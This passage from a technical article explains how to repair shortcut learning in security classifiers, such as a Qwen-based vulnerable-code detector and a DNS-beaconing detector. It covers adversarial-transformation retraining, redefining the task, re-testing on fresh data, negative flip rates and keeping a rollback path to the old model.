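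The experiment on vulnerable code used a Qwen model with 0.8 billion parameters, trained on Devign. Its rule classed a function as vulnerable if it contained an unsafe memory operation and at least one of four warning signs: a risky size calculation, a missing bounds check, an unchecked return value or an unchecked memory allocation. Dankworth and colleagues applied random chains of up to four semantics-preserving transformations to the training functions. They kept edited functions that changed the model's verdict for the standard attack, and those that changed whether the rule held for the concept attack. They then continued training on equal numbers of each.

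| Model | Accuracy | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 0.649 ± 0.008 | 0.514 ± 0.094 | 0.569 ± 0.046 |
| After the standard attack | 0.589 ± 0.037 | 0.407 ± 0.284 | 0.423 ± 0.167 |
| After the concept attack | 0.650 ± 0.003 | 0.551 ± 0.091 | 0.587 ± 0.040 |

The concept attack avoided the damage that the standard attack caused, but accuracy stayed the same, and the rise in F1 is smaller than its spread over five runs. These scores also come from unedited code, so they cannot show that the model relies less on names or comments. A test on unfamiliar transformations or repaired functions would be more relevant.

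The rule is also questionable, because a model that obeyed it perfectly would raise false alarms about functions whose callers already check the size.

### Redefining the task

Retraining will not help if the classifier's input does not determine the answer, as with the TensorFlow Lite function that is safe or vulnerable depending on its callers. The developer could also give the detector the function's callers, or require it to produce an input that triggers the flaw. For DNS beaconing, the detector could examine all of a device's lookups over a day instead of one flow at a time.

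Switching from classifying flows to classifying devices is slow because the developer needs new labels and analysts have to learn to investigate a different kind of alert. The old and new F1 scores are not comparable, since one counts flows and the other counts devices. It is fairer to compare how many of the same planted attacks each system finds and how many hours of analysts' time each requires.

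### Re-testing and keeping a way back

A developer who tries several repairs and keeps the one with the best test score needs new data for the final test, because that repair may have scored best by chance. The new data should come from another network, project or period, and include kinds of edit that the repair did not use. It should also include evasive inputs that the old classifier classified correctly. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) reports that an updated model can misclassify such inputs even when its predecessor did not.

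The operator can then run both classifiers on the same live traffic, with only the old one raising alerts. Where they agree, they are both right or both wrong, so any difference in their number of errors comes from the flows on which they disagree. Suppose they disagree on 2,000 flows a day, and analysts label a random 200. If the new classifier is right on 130 and the old one on 70, the new one makes about 600 fewer errors a day. Most of the reduction will be in false alarms, because attacks are rare, so the team should also add planted attacks to the traffic and count separately how many each classifier misses.

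A better average can hide new failures. Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues (2025), in *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection*, measured these with the negative flip rate:

NFR = (1/N) Σ 1[f_old(xᵢ) = yᵢ and f_new(xᵢ) ≠ yᵢ]

The negative flip rate is the share of items that the old model classified correctly and the new one gets wrong. If, out of 1,000 attacks, an update catches 60 that the old model missed but misses 40 that the old model caught, recall rises by two points and the negative flip rate is 4%. In tests on Android malware, updates commonly produced a rate of about 3%, and one combination of model and features reached 6.4%.

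Ghiani and colleagues reduced the rate by penalising the new model for departing from the old model's scores, with extra weight on items that the old model got right. With one updating method, this cut the rate from 3.4% to 1.2% on a dataset from 2017 to 2019, and recall fell by less than a point. On another dataset, the rate fell from 2.9% to 1.8%, but recall fell by almost four points. The penalty is risky after a shortcut repair because the old model often got items right by using the shortcut, so keeping the new model close to the old scores could preserve it. Training on the old model's pseudo-labels carries the same risk.

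Some negative flips are unavoidable because the old classifier caught certain attacks only through the shortcut. Switching to the new classifier would expose the network to these attacks, so the operator should first add a temporary rule that catches them.

To be able to switch back, the operator has to keep the old classifier, its threshold and the exact program that computes its features. The operator should also decide in advance when to switch back, such as when alerts double or the new classifier misses a planted attack that the old one caught. Switching back also restores the shortcut, which attackers may have learned about by then, so the temporary rules should stay in place until the new classifier has passed several rounds of unfamiliar planted attacks.
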